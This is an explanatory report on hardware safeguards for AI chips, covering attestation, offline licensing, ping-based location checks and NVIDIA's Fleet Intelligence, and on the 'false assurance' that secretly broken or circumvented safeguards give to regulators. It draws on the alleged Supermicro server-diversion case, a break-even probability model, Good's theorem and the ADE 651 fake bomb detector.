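# False assurance from compromised or circumvented AI chip safeguards

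## What AI chip safeguards report, and who relies on them

AI chips are processors that perform the many parallel calculations behind modern AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs most of the advanced ones. Governments restrict who may buy them. Researchers and legislators have also proposed safeguards to help with enforcement. These are features in or around a chip that report on its location or use, or restrict its use, for a regulator or treaty partner. A relying party is anyone who makes a decision based on such a report.

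An AI chip safeguard can fail without the people who rely on it noticing. Someone may compromise it so that it keeps issuing normal-looking reports, or circumvent it in a way the reports don't cover. The people relying on it then have false assurance, which is confidence in compliance based on a safeguard that no longer justifies that confidence. This can do more harm than an open failure, because a regulator that trusts the reports may permit more exports or send fewer inspectors.

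### Why governments want to keep track of chips

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which people can copy across borders, because a chip is a physical object in one place at a time. Few companies can make the best chips. NVIDIA dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates fabrication, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies essential machinery. High-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them affect few other chips. They also matter a great deal to AI progress. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade.

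The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, chiefly to limit military and surveillance use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that these rules depend on abilities they do not provide: checking who is using a chip after its sale, detecting when it is shipped on through a third country, and stopping a barred customer from renting the same computing power over the internet.

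Smugglers have exploited the gap. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual route. A shell company or distributor imports GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Consignments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied at the time that there was any evidence of diversion. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that at the start of December 2026, after eleven hours of questioning in Congress, Huang conceded that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

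Treaty proposals need similar reports for a different reason. States that agree to limit dangerous AI development will worry that others are cheating, and O'Gara and colleagues argue that this suspicion alone can push all of them to race. Reports that rivals can check would ease that pressure. The schemes that Ansari surveys include a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registries, caps on computation and chips that need a licence to run. According to Ansari, these schemes depend on hardware that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need.

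### Attestation, step by step

Most of these ideas start from attestation, a digitally signed statement from a device about its identity, software or settings. Suppose a GPU is in a Malaysian data centre, and a distant server, the verifier, has to check whether the GPU is genuine and running approved software. The exchange goes roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, the maker places a secret key in the chip. The matching public key lets anyone check a signature from the secret key without being able to produce one. The secret key, with the small part of the chip that guards it, is the root of trust: every later security claim depends on it. No usable copy may exist outside the chip, whether in a factory's records or in the hands of someone who has extracted it.

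2. The chip measures its software. It runs its firmware, the low-level code that operates the hardware, through a function that yields a short fingerprint, and a change to even one bit of the code changes the fingerprint. The measuring code has to be genuine, since altered code could supply whatever fingerprint would pass. The measurement also has to cover the software that matters, because anything outside it can change freely.

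3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, a long random number that it uses only once. Without this, an operator could record a good reply in January and play it back in June, after tampering with the chip. The numbers must therefore be unpredictable and must not repeat.

4. The chip signs the challenge and the fingerprints together and returns them. The signature ties the measurement to this chip and this moment, provided that the signing circuit accepts fingerprints only from the chip's own measuring code. If an outsider can feed it other text to sign, the tie is gone.

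5. The verifier checks the signature and then the maker's certificate, in which the maker vouches that this public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model. The maker must have protected its own signing key, certified only real chips, and withdrawn the certificate of any chip whose key has leaked.

6. The verifier compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values and returns a pass or a fail, and the relying party decides what to do. The list has to be correct and current, or firmware with a known hole will pass. The relying party also has to avoid reading too much into the result.

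Passing an attestation check means only that something holding a certified key signed an approved measurement in answer to the latest challenge. It does not identify the chip's location, the customer renting it or the model running on it. The reply also looks the same when a condition the check depends on has failed. For example, someone with a copied key can produce mathematically valid signatures, so the verifier cannot distinguish them from the chip's own by checking the signature.

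NVIDIA sells a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that works this way. According to NVIDIA's May 2026 introduction to the service, a small program on the customer's server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them with a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA's root of trust. The program sends the measurements to an NVIDIA service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware. The service returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. NVIDIA thus supplies the key, the certificate, the approved values and the verifier. Intel runs its own attestation service that can check two NVIDIA models, the H100 and the newer B200, but the evidence it checks still depends on a key inside NVIDIA's chip.

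### Offline licensing

Attestation only reports on a chip, whereas offline licensing would make the chip stop unless its owner kept renewing a licence. The chip holds the public key of a licensing authority and a counter of permitted computation. The authority signs a licence for that chip, and the chip checks the signature and adds to the counter. Every calculation lowers the counter, and the chip stops when it reaches zero. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip needs no network connection. A licence is a short file that an operator could carry into the building by hand.

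Ansari describes a design by the compute security researcher James Petrie that would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each guarding a piece of essential circuitry and checking licences independently. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The blocks also generate random numbers that prevent an operator from reusing an old licence, as the verifier's challenge does in attestation. Scattering the blocks provides redundancy but leaves each one physically exposed. A rival design puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. A single processor is easier to harden, but the whole safeguard depends on it.

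Either design works only if the authority's signing key stays secret, the counter never runs backwards, and the guarded circuitry cannot be bypassed. Unlike a verifier, the relying party does not necessarily receive a report. It withholds a renewal and infers that the chip has stopped. If the chip keeps running, the relying party will not know unless it has some other way to observe the data centre.

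### Location from a timed reply

Satellite positioning works poorly in data centres because, as Transformer explains, GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake. Ping-based location verification instead uses a trusted "landmark" server at a known location, which sends the chip a challenge and times how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the round-trip time sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

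If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the distance d satisfies d ≤ v × t / 2, divided by two because the signal travels out and back. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km in a millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. The relying party can safely use the lower limit only if it knows that the signal went by fibre all the way. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious verifier would use 150 km.

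The time the chip takes to compute its signature also raises the distance limit, by 150 km per millisecond. The verifier could subtract the chip's usual signing time, but this assumes that no other device holding the same key can sign faster. A device that did could be farther away than the calculated limit.

Ordinary network congestion and slow replies can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so they cause false alarms, not false passes. Many uses also do not require a tight distance limit. For example, Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, so a landmark in Kuala Lumpur that received a reply within 10 milliseconds could place the chip within 1,500 km and rule out China. That reply would not show whether the chip was in Malaysia or Singapore, which are separated by a narrow strait, and ruling out China for data centres near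 its border would require much faster replies.

The cost looks modest. IAPS estimates, as cited by Transformer, that the scheme would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. A demonstration on H100 chips used rented Google servers instead. But the timing check is only as reliable as the attestation inside it, because the landmark measures its distance to whatever holds the secret key. The relying party has to assume that the chip still holds that key.

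### What exists in December 2026

Attestation is available in chips on the market. Ping-based location verification has worked in demonstrations, and NVIDIA has built similar software, though it is unclear how much of it the company now uses. Offline licensing is still a proposal, as is the tamper-resistant metering of a chip's computation that some licensing designs require. The H100 already has counters for its calculations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari judges that metering fit for governance still needs research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

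The terms of NVIDIA's location software have changed quickly. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in. TechInformed, citing Reuters, added that the software would estimate a chip's approximate location from how long it took to communicate with NVIDIA's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. When NVIDIA announced the monitoring service in December 2025, it described opt-in software that customers would install themselves and that could read data from a GPU but not change its settings. The company also said that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

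NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service then became mandatory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with the service to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use the service, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. By then the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as O'Gara and colleagues give for one frontier developer's training cluster. Antipov (2026), in the Russian security news report *Маячок в видеокарте?*, adds that NVIDIA has not said when chips already sold must join.

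Fleet Intelligence also monitors older chips, but NVIDIA says it offers attestation, a cryptographic check, only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. It therefore monitors the H100, from the earlier Hopper generation, without attesting it, although Intel's service can.

Antipov reports that NVIDIA does not disclose exactly how the service establishes location. According to the manual, NVIDIA's *Usage*, the operator can enter a "compute zone", a label for the site where a group of machines sits, and can withdraw a machine from the service altogether, for instance when retiring it. The release notes, NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, list a location field and an option to download an inventory report that NVIDIA has digitally signed. The signature protects the report against later alteration, but it does not correct an entry that was wrong when the operator typed it. The location in such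 a report could be based on what the customer entered, a rough estimate from network delays, or a signed reply whose timing sets a firm limit on distance, and an auditor should want to know which.

### Who acts on the reports

The main user of safeguard reports today is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that BIS uses Fleet Intelligence records in its audits. NVIDIA also relies on these records when deciding whom to accept as a partner, although it says it will keep visiting customer sites after delivery. BIS therefore depends on a company that profits from the exports being audited and that, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the same article, had until then opposed tighter controls.

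BIS also needs to know who is using a chip, because a barred customer can use it from abroad even when its reported location is correct. BIS's rules of November 2026 target companies that get remote access to restricted chips through data centres in third countries. The rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and sellers already hope that monitoring will help them obtain one. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it win approval, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Congress is also considering location checks in a bill called the Chip Security Act.

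A treaty partner would be in a weaker position than BIS. It would have to rely on a root of trust designed by a company in a rival state, inside machines that the rival controlled and could open. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips, according to Transformer. Ansari argues that against an opponent with a state's resources, the realistic aim is hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as the seals used by international nuclear inspectors do, rather than tamper-proof hardware. Such hardware protects a treaty partner only if someone it trusts can inspect the chips.

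## What counts as false assurance

Suppose BIS lets a company export 1,000 GPUs to a data centre in Malaysia on condition that they stay there, and uses a location safeguard to check that they do. The safeguard can be in any of four states, and each would lead BIS to a different conclusion about where the GPUs are if the company then sent them on to China.

| Condition of the safeguard | Result of the check after the GPUs reach China | What BIS concludes |
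|---|---|---|
| Working | Fail | The GPUs have left Malaysia |
| Openly broken | Possibly a pass | Nothing, because BIS knows that a pass is worthless |
| Secretly broken | Pass | The GPUs are still in Malaysia |
| Absent | No result | Nothing, because BIS knows that it has no report |

A broken safeguard misleads BIS with false reports only if BIS does not know it is broken. If BIS knows, it ignores the reports, even if they are identical to those from a secretly broken safeguard. It can then send inspectors, ask for other evidence or refuse the next licence, just as if the GPUs had never carried a safeguard.

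"Secretly" here means that the party relying on the safeguard does not know it is broken. The operator who broke it knows, and the chip's maker or a foreign intelligence service may know too. Under a treaty with several members, one state could know that a safeguard is broken while another does not.

A secretly broken safeguard can still produce a correct report. If the operator has broken it but has not yet moved the GPUs, the report that they are in Malaysia is true. BIS's confidence is still misplaced, because BIS would receive the same report if the GPUs were in Shenzhen. False assurance therefore begins when the safeguard is broken, which may be months before the first forbidden shipment.

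### Breaks and circumvention

An operator breaks a safeguard by making it issue false reports or stop restricting use, for example by copying a chip's secret key and answering location checks from another machine. Circumventing a safeguard means avoiding it while it still works, for example by leaving the chip in Malaysia and renting it to a barred Chinese company. In the rental case, every report that BIS receives is true, but an official would be wrong to conclude from the chip's location that nobody in China is using it.

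Broken and circumvented safeguards need different remedies. After a break, the vendor has to repair or replace something in the chip or the software around it. Better chip security does not stop circumvention, since an engineer who examined the rented chip would find nothing wrong with it. The relying party has to check more, for instance by asking for customer records as well as locations.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that covert evasion could bring large economic or military advantages, which gives AI developers and governments a strong motive to tamper with the hardware. Circumventing the safeguard could bring the same advantages, and one way to do so, renting a chip through an intermediary, requires no laboratory.

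### Would the relying party act differently if it knew?

A failed safeguard gives false assurance if the party relying on it would act differently once told exactly how it had failed. If BIS would halt a shipment or send inspectors, for example, it has been relying on something false. Similar failures that would not change what the relying party does may still cause harm, but they do not count as false assurance.

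Suppose smugglers divert 100 out of 1,000 consignments and a working safeguard catches 95 of the diversions. An agency that knows this miss rate expects about five diversions to slip through, and it can plan for them by inspecting a random sample of the consignments that passed. If the smugglers secretly break the safeguard, all 100 diverted consignments pass, but the agency still expects about five. Its false assurance consists of the other 95, for which it has made no allowance. Breaking the safeguard also lets the smugglers plan a shipment of 10,000 GPUs in the expectation that it will pass, which they could not do when the chance was one in twenty.

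A false alarm is the opposite error from false assurance. If network congestion sets one off, BIS may waste an inspector's trip or delay a legitimate sale. After enough false alarms, officials could start ignoring real ones. That still wouldn't be false assurance, because the real alarms would be correct and officials would have chosen to disregard them.

Officials may also practice security theater, keeping up a measure for show when they already know it is weak. Telling them about the weakness would not change their conduct, but they can still create false assurance in others. A legislature that permits more exports because officials have praised a safeguard is a relying party too, and it may not know that the safeguard is weak.

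False assurance requires that somebody has broken or circumvented a safeguard without the relying party knowing, and that the relying party would act differently if it knew. BIS would also act differently if it learned that a data centre's owner had been convicted of smuggling, but that alone is not false assurance, because no safeguard has failed.

### Three hard cases

**A forbidden customer uses the chip remotely.** A barred company rents a chip that correctly reports that it is in an approved country. The report doesn't mislead an official who only wants to know whether the hardware has moved, but an official who approves more exports in the belief that China gains nothing from these chips has false assurance. BIS knows that such use occurs, since its rules of November 2026 target it, but it may not know how much occurs. If BIS allows for a little while barred customers are using half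 of a data centre's capacity, it still has false assurance, because it would act differently if it knew the figure.

**Some chips are missing from the registry.** Suppose a state lists 100,000 chips in a treaty registry and keeps another 10,000 off it. Every compliance report from the listed chips is true, but the unlisted chips have no safeguards. The treaty partner doesn't know the unlisted chips exist, so the reports give it false assurance that the state complies.

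*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies this limit in a proposal for "compliance-locked" chips, which would themselves enforce an agreement's rules. These chips offer technical assurance only after someone has located the chip factories and perhaps the older computing clusters, probably with satellite images and other non-technical means. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence has a smaller version of this problem, since a clean inventory omits any machine the operator has withdrawn.

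**The vendor knows of a flaw and the regulator does not.** Until somebody exploits the flaw, the safeguard's reports are still accurate. The regulator would act differently if it knew of the flaw, so it is overconfident, but it is not yet falsely assured. Once an operator exploits the flaw, the regulator faces a secret break, even if the vendor has known about the weakness for years. The regulator has no way to see when this first happens. The danger is greater where the vendor also runs the verifier, as NVIDIA does, because the vendor then decides when flawed firmware stops passing verification.

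### The Supermicro dummy servers

A criminal case in New York concerns older checks, in which auditors and officials visit a warehouse and look at the machines. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of an American server manufacturer. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The US Department of Justice does not name the manufacturer in its press release about the case, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), Supermicro confirmed its link to the three men and noted that it was not a defendant.

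Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers containing restricted NVIDIA GPUs, supposedly for the firm's own use. Many of the servers travelled from the United States through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in total in 2024 and 2025. The US Department of Justice gives a specific figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. New export restrictions were due on 13 May. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a text that Liaw allegedly sent to a Company-1 executive: "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

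The main obstacle was Supermicro's compliance team, which had to be convinced that Company-1 would keep the servers. According to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the team put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor from among Supermicro's employees to handle an audit that began in late 2024.

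A more rigorous audit was due in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the group filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. The US Department of Justice says there were thousands of dummies, while Gerut says hundreds. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus from the hotel. During the audit, according to the indictment, Supermicro's compliance employee was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses, and orders resumed within days.

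In December 2025, BIS sent an export officer to make its own check. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing some of the same dummies by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael", from Company-1's law firm, and answered questions.

If the allegations are true, this was a break. Like a secret key in attestation, a serial label in a warehouse ties the object being inspected to an entry in a record. With the labels on replicas, the inspection produces a false count. The friendly auditor corrupted the assessment of the evidence. Supermicro's compliance team also meets the condition about conduct, since it had held shipments when it had doubts, and new orders went ahead after the August audit. The evidence about BIS is weaker because the March release describes the December staging as an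 attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was deceived.

In another review, in 2024, a Supermicro board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that the alleged smuggling was under way at the time. If the 11 transactions included none of Company-1's orders, the review's findings could all have been correct and still have given the directors false assurance.

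The case is only partly resolved. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. In August 2026, the company announced that its independent directors had finished their investigation and found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, though the company dismissed some staff for breaking its policies.

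On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao and Chang are fugitives. The charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao remain unproved.

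Attestation would have made the alleged deception much harder. A replica has no secret key, so it cannot sign a challenge, and a timed reply would have tested whether the real GPU was near the warehouse. The auditors would have needed the servers unpacked and switched on, and a service that could attest each model. But someone who had copied the keys could have faked the replies without a warehouse full of replicas or 100 workers to arrange them.

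## When a secretly broken safeguard is worse than none

Someone who had copied a chip's keys could send BIS false reports for years, but the false reports alone would not leave BIS worse off than having no reports. If BIS kept sending inspectors exactly as before, they would find whatever they would have found anyway. The claim that a secretly broken safeguard is worse than none therefore needs four premises:

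1. The relying party relaxes its other precautions because of the safeguard.
2. The people whom the safeguard should restrain have the break.
3. The break stays hidden for a long time.
4. The resulting loss is greater than what the safeguard gained.

### The break-even probability

Suppose BIS is deciding whether to adopt a location safeguard for GPUs going to Malaysia. Five quantities matter:

- L0 is the expected loss from diverted chips with no safeguard.
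- L1 is the expected loss with a working safeguard.
- L2 is the expected loss with a secretly broken safeguard.
- B is the benefit of relaxing other controls, such as fewer inspection trips and more legitimate trade.
- q is the chance that somebody has secretly broken the safeguard.

With the safeguard, BIS's expected loss is (1 − q)L1 + qL2 − B. BIS gets the benefit B whether or not the safeguard works, because it saves on inspections either way. The safeguard is worse than none when this total is greater than L0:

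(1 − q)L1 + qL2 − B > L0

Solving for q gives the break-even point:

q > (B + L0 − L1) / (L2 − L1)

The numerator is what BIS gains from a working safeguard, and the denominator is how much a secret break adds to the loss. If L0 = 40, L1 = 10, L2 = 110 and B = 10, in any unit of harm, the break-even probability is (10 + 40 − 10) / (110 − 10) = 0.40. BIS would then be better off without the safeguard if the chance of a secret break were above 40%.

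If BIS adopts the safeguard but relaxes nothing, B is zero. A secret break then leaves BIS where it would have been with no safeguard, so L2 = L0. The break-even point becomes (L0 − L1) / (L0 − L1) = 1, and since no probability can exceed 1, the safeguard is never worse than none, apart from its price. Even with a 40% chance of a secret break, it would cut the expected loss from 40 to 22, so it would be worth buying at any price below 18.

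The table compares BIS's options at different values of q, on the assumption that a working safeguard holds the loss to 10 whether or not BIS relaxes its other controls. Where BIS relaxes them, the figures are net of the benefit B.

| Chance of a secret break | No safeguard | Safeguard, other controls kept | Safeguard, other controls relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 11.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 40 | 13 | 10 |
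| 20% | 40 | 16 | 20 |
| 40% | 40 | 22 | 40 |
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 60 |

BIS benefits from relaxing its other controls only if q is below B / (L2 − L0), which is 10/70, or about 14%. If q is between 14% and 40%, BIS is better off with the safeguard than without it, but it would be even better off if it also kept its inspectors. Comparing the safeguard only with having no safeguard would miss this better option.

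### How well the premises fit AI chips

**Relaxing other precautions.** Chip sellers already hope that monitoring will help them get export licences, and if BIS grants licences on that basis, it is relaxing a control. NVIDIA, however, says it will keep visiting customer sites, which would preserve a separate check. Precautions can also slip without a policy change. An inspector with fifty data centres to cover and time for ten will probably start with the ones that have no clean reports. The effect on losses depends mostly on how many extra exports officials approve.

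A secret way to break a safeguard does harm when a smuggler or a treaty violator has it. If only a university researcher knows of it and tells nobody, it doesn't help anyone smuggle GPUs. The danger is particular to AI chips because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the users themselves could be the attackers. Security features in ordinary computers often protect the owner from outsiders, but a chip safeguard also has to withstand the owner, who can keep the chip in a laboratory for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges that the relevant features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. This makes breaks more likely, but it does not show that any smuggler has one.

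L2 grows every month that the break stays hidden, because BIS keeps approving shipments based on false reports. If BIS discovered the break early enough to hold L2 to 60 instead of 110, the break-even point would rise to 40/50, or 80%. Some of the damage would remain after discovery. BIS cannot recall GPUs that have already reached China, and it would need time to hire and train inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that fixing a flawed security feature could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

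Adopting the safeguard can leave BIS worse off only if L2 is greater than L0 + B, which is 50 in this example. Otherwise the break-even point is 100% or higher. L2 could plausibly be that high if BIS allowed 10,000 GPUs into a country where it would otherwise have allowed 1,000. A smuggler who could reliably break the safeguard could then divert more GPUs than the country would have had without it.

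### Why free information should not hurt

In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower the expected utility of someone who weighs it correctly. His theorem seems to rule out the claim that a secretly broken safeguard can be worse than none. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of the theorem to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

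The proof compares choosing an action before seeing a report with choosing one afterwards. Let P(r) be the probability of receiving report r, and let EU(a | r) be the expected utility of action a once report r has arrived. Someone who has to choose without the report can get at most

max over a of [ Σ P(r) × EU(a | r) ]

where the sum runs over all possible reports. Someone who sees the report first can choose the best action for each one, and gets

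Σ P(r) × [ max over a of EU(a | r) ]

A person who has seen the report can expect to do at least as well as they would without it, because they can still take the same action. They can expect to do better if some possible report would lead them to a better action.

In the table, for example, BIS can pick the better of the two columns with a safeguard if it knows q. It would relax its other controls when q is 5% or 10% and keep them when q is 20% or more. Its expected loss would then be 5, 10, 16, 22 or 28, always less than 40. To do this, BIS needs to know only how likely a break is, not whether this particular safeguard is broken.

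In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theorem's general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the assumptions behind it. With chip safeguards, those assumptions can fail if BIS misjudges the odds, if a law or treaty fixes how much BIS relies on a safeguard, or if an opponent reacts to that reliance.

**Misjudged odds.** Good calculated expected utility using the decision maker's own probabilities, so his theorem doesn't protect against wrong ones. If BIS believes q is 5%, it will relax its controls and expect a loss of 5. If q is really 60%, the expected loss is 60, or 20 more than with no safeguard. BIS would also have to keep updating its estimate as chips age and researchers find flaws.

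A law or treaty can force a regulator to keep relying on a safeguard it no longer trusts. Suppose a law entitles exporters to a licence whenever their chips pass a location check. Even if BIS comes to suspect that q is 50%, it cannot refuse the licences or go back to its old controls. Its expected loss is then 50, compared with 25 if it had kept those controls and 40 with no safeguard.

The United States made a similar argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The protocol would have added declarations of relevant facilities and visits to some of them. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the decision in a July statement, published as International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would “Not Achieve its Objectives”* (2001). The United States alone had thousands,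 if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and Mahley expected the declarations to cover an almost random selection. In November, Bolton (2001) argued in *US Statement to the Fifth BWC Review Conference* that violators would leave their secret sites undeclared and still get the treaty's "stamp of approval", while the protocol lulled everyone else into a "false sense of security". For chips, this would be called circumvention, because the declarations could all be true and still omit the forbidden work.

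The two statements are in tension. Mahley had said the protocol would not increase American confidence in compliance. If so, it could hardly have given false assurance to the officials who held that view. Bolton's argument holds only if other governments, or later American officials, would have trusted the protocol more than Mahley did, or if a clean record would have made it harder to act against a suspected violator. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control agreements, replied to critics that nobody had intended the protocol to detect violations with high confidence. A party that understands this limit can use a weak check without relaxing its other precautions.

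Good's theorem assumes that getting information does not change the facts that decide whether an action succeeds. An opponent who reacts can change those facts. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) makes the same distinction for a related result by the statistician David Blackwell. Extra noise in an observation cannot help a rational decision maker acting alone, but a player in a game with others can be better off with less information.

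*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser that wants to help the defender. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and the defender can guess which one or decline to guess. The defender loses 10 for a wrong guess. The attacker chooses move L or R at the same time as the defender acts.

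Without the adviser, the defender declines to guess, the attacker's best move is R, and the defender gets 3. With the adviser, the defender learns the true state and guesses correctly. If the attacker still played R, the defender would get 4. But the attacker expects the correct guess and switches to L, so the defender gets 2. The information was true and free, and the defender responded to it rationally, but did worse because the attacker knew the defender would have it.

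Mattsson and colleagues connect this to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that information can have negative value in strategic situations. They also show that the loss could be prevented if the adviser could bind itself in advance to say nothing useful. The attacker would then go back to R, and the defender would get 3 again.

Public information can cause a similar problem. In another of their games, half of all defenders are strong and half are weak. An attacker who cannot tell them apart makes a minor attack, and every defender gets a payoff of 2. Once an adviser can publicly prove that a defender is strong, the attacker leaves the proven defenders alone and assumes that the rest are weak. The weak defenders then suffer major attacks, and the defenders' average payoff falls to −3.5. Likewise, if BIS published a list of data centres with working safeguards, smugglers would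 learn which ones had none.

Relaxing chip inspections makes a broken safeguard more valuable to smugglers, so they have more reason to pay for a break. Suppose q is 10% while BIS keeps its inspectors but rises to 50% once BIS relies on the safeguard alone. An official who assumed that q would stay at 10% would relax the controls, expecting a loss of 10, but the expected loss would be 50. If BIS instead made a binding public commitment to keep inspecting, q would stay at 10% and the expected loss would be 13, far less than the 40 without a safeguard.

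### The ADE 651

The ADE 651 was a fake bomb detector that Iraqi security forces used at checkpoints for most of a decade. It was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna that was supposed to point towards explosives, and it had no working electronics. Unlike a compromised safeguard, it had never worked, but it is a real example of what happens when people rely on a device whose readings contain no information.

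The seller was James McCormick, the sole director of the British company ATSC. In sentencing remarks published as *R -v- James McCormick* (2013), Judge Richard Hone said ATSC had sold more than 7,000 devices to Iraq and other buyers, for $2,500 to $30,000 each. McCormick had modelled them on a failed golf-ball finder, and each cost less than $50. One composite invoice showed more than $38 million in sales to Iraq over nearly three years, and McCormick admitted to more than $50 million in total sales. The BBC's *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed* gives the invoice in pounds, but the judge's remarks give it in dollars.

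Iraq seems to have paid much more than ATSC's invoice. Hendawi (2016), in *Iraq finally bans fake bomb detectors after July 3 blast*, puts the spending at nearly $60 million, while View from LL2's *R v McCormick* gives $122 million, based on reports by the US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction. Bribes may explain part of the gap. According to the Iraqi Interior Ministry's inspector general, 75% of the contract's value went to Iraqi officials as kickbacks. Taking 75% off $122 million leaves about $30 million, which is closer to the invoice.

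The evidence that the device was useless is strong. Dale Murray, who ran an explosives centre at Sandia, an American national laboratory, said that none of the similar devices the centre had tested did better than chance. Hone reached the same conclusion about the ADE 651. If one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, one in 10,000 of the cars that such a device clears will carry one too. A commander who understood this would search the same cars as they would without the device.

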